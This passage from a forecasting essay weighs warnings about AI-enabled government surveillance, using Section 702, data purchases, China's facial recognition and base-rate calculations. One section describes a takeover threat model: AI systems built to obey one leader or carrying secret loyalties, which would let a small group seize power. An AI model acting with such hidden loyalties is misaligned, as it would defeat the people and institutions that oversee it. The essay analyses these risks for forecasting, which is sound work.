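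Agencies can also get plenty of data without breaking any rules. In June 2026, the Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* extended its protection of location history to cases where the government compels a company to hand over even a short period of it. Just Security explained that agencies don't think this protection covers data they buy. In an April speech, a senator listed the FBI, two immigration agencies and the Pentagon as buyers of location data (Congressional Record, 2026). The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, warned in a brief in Anthropic's case that AI tools applied to the government's huge datasets could discourage speech and make discriminatory profiling easier (ACLU and CDT, 2026).

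Existing safeguards are also poorly suited to AI. According to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a Texas Law Review article, intelligence agencies have probably used AI tools in Section 702 surveillance for several years, while Congress has debated a warrant requirement that mostly addresses older concerns.

A deeper problem, described in *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026), is that the usual rules for storing and querying protected data assume separate records that someone can label, find and delete, while a model stores statistical patterns. Guidance from 2024 requires agencies to follow those rules when they train a model further on such data. It may be unclear whether asking the resulting model about an American counts as a query. The FBI and the Justice Department disagreed about whether even using a simple filtering menu counted as one.

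Finally, AI might mean that fewer people know about a program, so fewer could refuse to take part or tell a reporter. That would make misuse easier to start and harder to document. A forecaster should therefore expect more misuse, but not necessarily more confirmed cases by a given date. Years without a scandal would also be weaker evidence that officials are behaving well.

### Reasons to lower them

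In a 2018 talk, Ben Garfinkel argued that automation could make surveillance both less intrusive and easier to supervise. A program can examine data and show people only what matters, much as a bomb-sniffing dog lets police leave most bags closed. Unlike a human analyst, it has no personal motive to look up a former girlfriend. It can also keep a reliable log, and auditors can measure its error rate.

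Garfinkel gave the example of police looking for someone who robbed three banks. Normally they would collect tens of thousands of people's phone records from cell towers near the banks and search for anyone who was at all three. Secure multiparty computation can identify the people who appear in all three sets of records without showing police anyone else's.

These benefits depend on officials choosing such systems and reading the logs. Flock's license plate system logged every search, yet some officers misused it for months or years before anyone checked. Logs are also more useful for catching an officer who breaks the rules than an agency whose leaders order the search, so logging should lower estimates of personal misuse more than estimates of political targeting.

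Institutions may adopt AI slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that human and organizational change, more than AI's capabilities, will determine how fast its effects arrive. This seems right for many police departments, but spy agencies have been quicker. Lin's order cites news reports that the NSA began deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model, around April 2026. Anthropic announced the model that month, weeks after the Pentagon labeled the company a security risk.

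AI also can't analyze data that an agency doesn't have. The NSA's phone program was missing most call records by 2013, and encryption can make a wiretap useless. Such gaps make a complete picture of "any person's life" less likely, although AI personas could get around encryption by joining the conversation.

The next table gives rough estimates of the chance that each warning will eventually prove at least partly true. The adjustments are judgments, and other forecasters could reasonably choose different ones.

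| Warning | Base rate | Adjusted estimate | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 57% | 75–90% | Analysis is now cheap, though data remain incomplete |
| Privacy International | 57% | 60–75% | Agencies are adopting AI quickly, but secrecy will hide how they use it |
| Patel | 80% | 80–90% | The rules assume that people type each search |
| Ball | 79% | 50–70% | Informants are an old method, but the scenario is very specific |
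| Davidson and colleagues | None | None | Almost no comparable cases |

### Evidence from China

American history is of little help in judging AI surveillance by a government without competitive elections, independent courts or a free press. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied facial recognition in China. They combined local governments' purchasing contracts with a database of unrest drawn from news reports.

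Simply comparing places with more and less facial recognition would be misleading, because police may buy more of it where they expect trouble. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather outside but should have little direct effect on police purchases. They found two links:

1. Where good weather led to more unrest, local authorities afterward bought more facial recognition.
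2. In places that had already bought more of it, equally good weather led to less unrest.

The second finding is fairly good evidence that the technology helped to suppress protest, but it isn't conclusive. Places that bought more of it may also have had more capable police, and censorship could make a place look calm in data drawn from news reports. The technology was facial recognition, so the results may not apply to language models.

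The study also examined a state that was already authoritarian. It supports Senator Church's 1975 warning that surveillance technology would help a dictator who had taken power, but doesn't show that such technology makes a dictatorship more likely.

### Warnings that a few people could seize power

Davidson and his colleagues examined how a dictatorship might begin. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some refuse. AI could replace many of these soldiers and officials. They described three dangers: AI systems built to obey one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful AI. By their reasoning, a military model that refuses some orders is a safeguard, although the appeals court treated Claude's restrictions as a risk.

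The surveillance record gives no useful base rate for this warning because only two comparable predictions have had a fair test. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that have never happened, doesn't solve the problem. After *n* years without an event, the rule gives a chance of *k* / (*n* + *k* + 1) that at least one will occur in the next *k* years.

- Counting from the *Olmstead* decision in 1928, the chance that free government ends within ten years is 10 / (98 + 10 + 1), or about 9 percent.
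- Counting from 1789, when the Constitution took effect, it is 10 / (237 + 10 + 1), or about 4 percent.

The choice of starting year more than doubles the answer, and neither figure accounts for AI. Both counts also treat the country as free during periods when many Black Americans could not vote. Coups in other countries are common enough to count, but most happened in poorer countries with weaker institutions.

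A forecaster has to rely mainly on the argument itself, but can also watch for early signs, such as whether military AI systems will refuse illegal orders and whether anyone outside the chain of command can read their logs. The lack of a base rate justifies a wide range of estimates, but it doesn't justify assuming that the risk is zero.

### Turning a vague warning into a forecast

Patel's warning that language models erode the rules has no deadline and no agreed test. A checkable version would be that by December 31, 2028, the US government will publish a FISA court opinion, inspector general's report or compliance report finding that an agency broke the rules for Section 702 data while using a language model.

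About 80 percent of past warnings about rule-breaking proved at least partly true. The forecast starts from that base rate because a single violation would be enough to make it come true. It then needs four adjustments.

| Adjustment | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that such rule-breaking ever becomes known, after allowing for AI | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| Chance that it becomes known by the end of 2028, if officials publish as promptly as in the past | 35% | 50% | 65% |
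| Chance that officials don't delay the document past the deadline | 55% | 70% | 85% |
| Chance that the public version mentions a language model | 55% | 70% | 85% |
| Result of multiplying the four | 8% | 21% | 42% |

The first adjustment raises the base rate slightly, because easier searches and badly fitting rules seem to matter more than better logs. The second is needed because the historical warnings had no deadline. The FBI's improper batch search of March 2017 took about two and a half years to become public, so a violation in early 2026 could surface before the deadline, but one in 2028 probably wouldn't.

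The third adjustment reflects the government's recent secrecy. Officials missed the legal deadline for releasing the FISA court's March 2026 opinion. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) accused the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct. The fourth adjustment accounts for the fact that officials black out descriptions of their tools.

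Section 702's expiration changes little, because collection continues for now and violations that have already happened would still count.

A reasonable forecast is about 20 percent, with a range of 10 to 35 percent. The range is narrower than the table's extremes because the four guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. The forecast is far below the 80 percent base rate mostly because of the deadline and secrecy, and none of the adjustments depends on officials behaving better. A "no" in 2028 would therefore be only weak evidence that agencies had followed the rules.

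If officials release the March 2026 opinion and it describes one of the disputed filtering tools as a language model, the answer to the forecast question could become "yes" that day.

### Other questions worth tracking

| Question | What would settle it | Starting range |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028, will evidence show that a US federal agency used an AI persona to join a private group planning a protest? | A court finding, inspector general's report or authenticated agency document | 5–20% |
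| By June 30, 2027, will the full appeals court agree to rehear Anthropic's case? | The court's docket | 25–50% |
| By the end of 2027, will Congress require a warrant before federal agencies buy Americans' location data? | A signed law | 5–15% |
| By the end of 2028, will Britain's surveillance regulator, IPCO, report that an intelligence agency broke the rules while using AI? | IPCO's annual reports | 10–25% |

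The question about Anthropic shows how easily a reference class can mislead. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted a rehearing because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings, but a base rate would also have to include the petitions it rejected. Full appeals courts reject nearly all petitions for rehearing.

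The estimate for Congress is low because lawmakers were already deadlocked over Section 702 in July. Foundation for American Innovation's *Time to Make a Deal* (2026) described the deadlock as an opportunity for compromise, so a serious negotiation would be a reason to raise the estimate. The British question allows for slow publication. IPCO's report on 2023 came out in 2025, so reports published by a deadline at the end of 2028 would probably cover conduct only through 2026.
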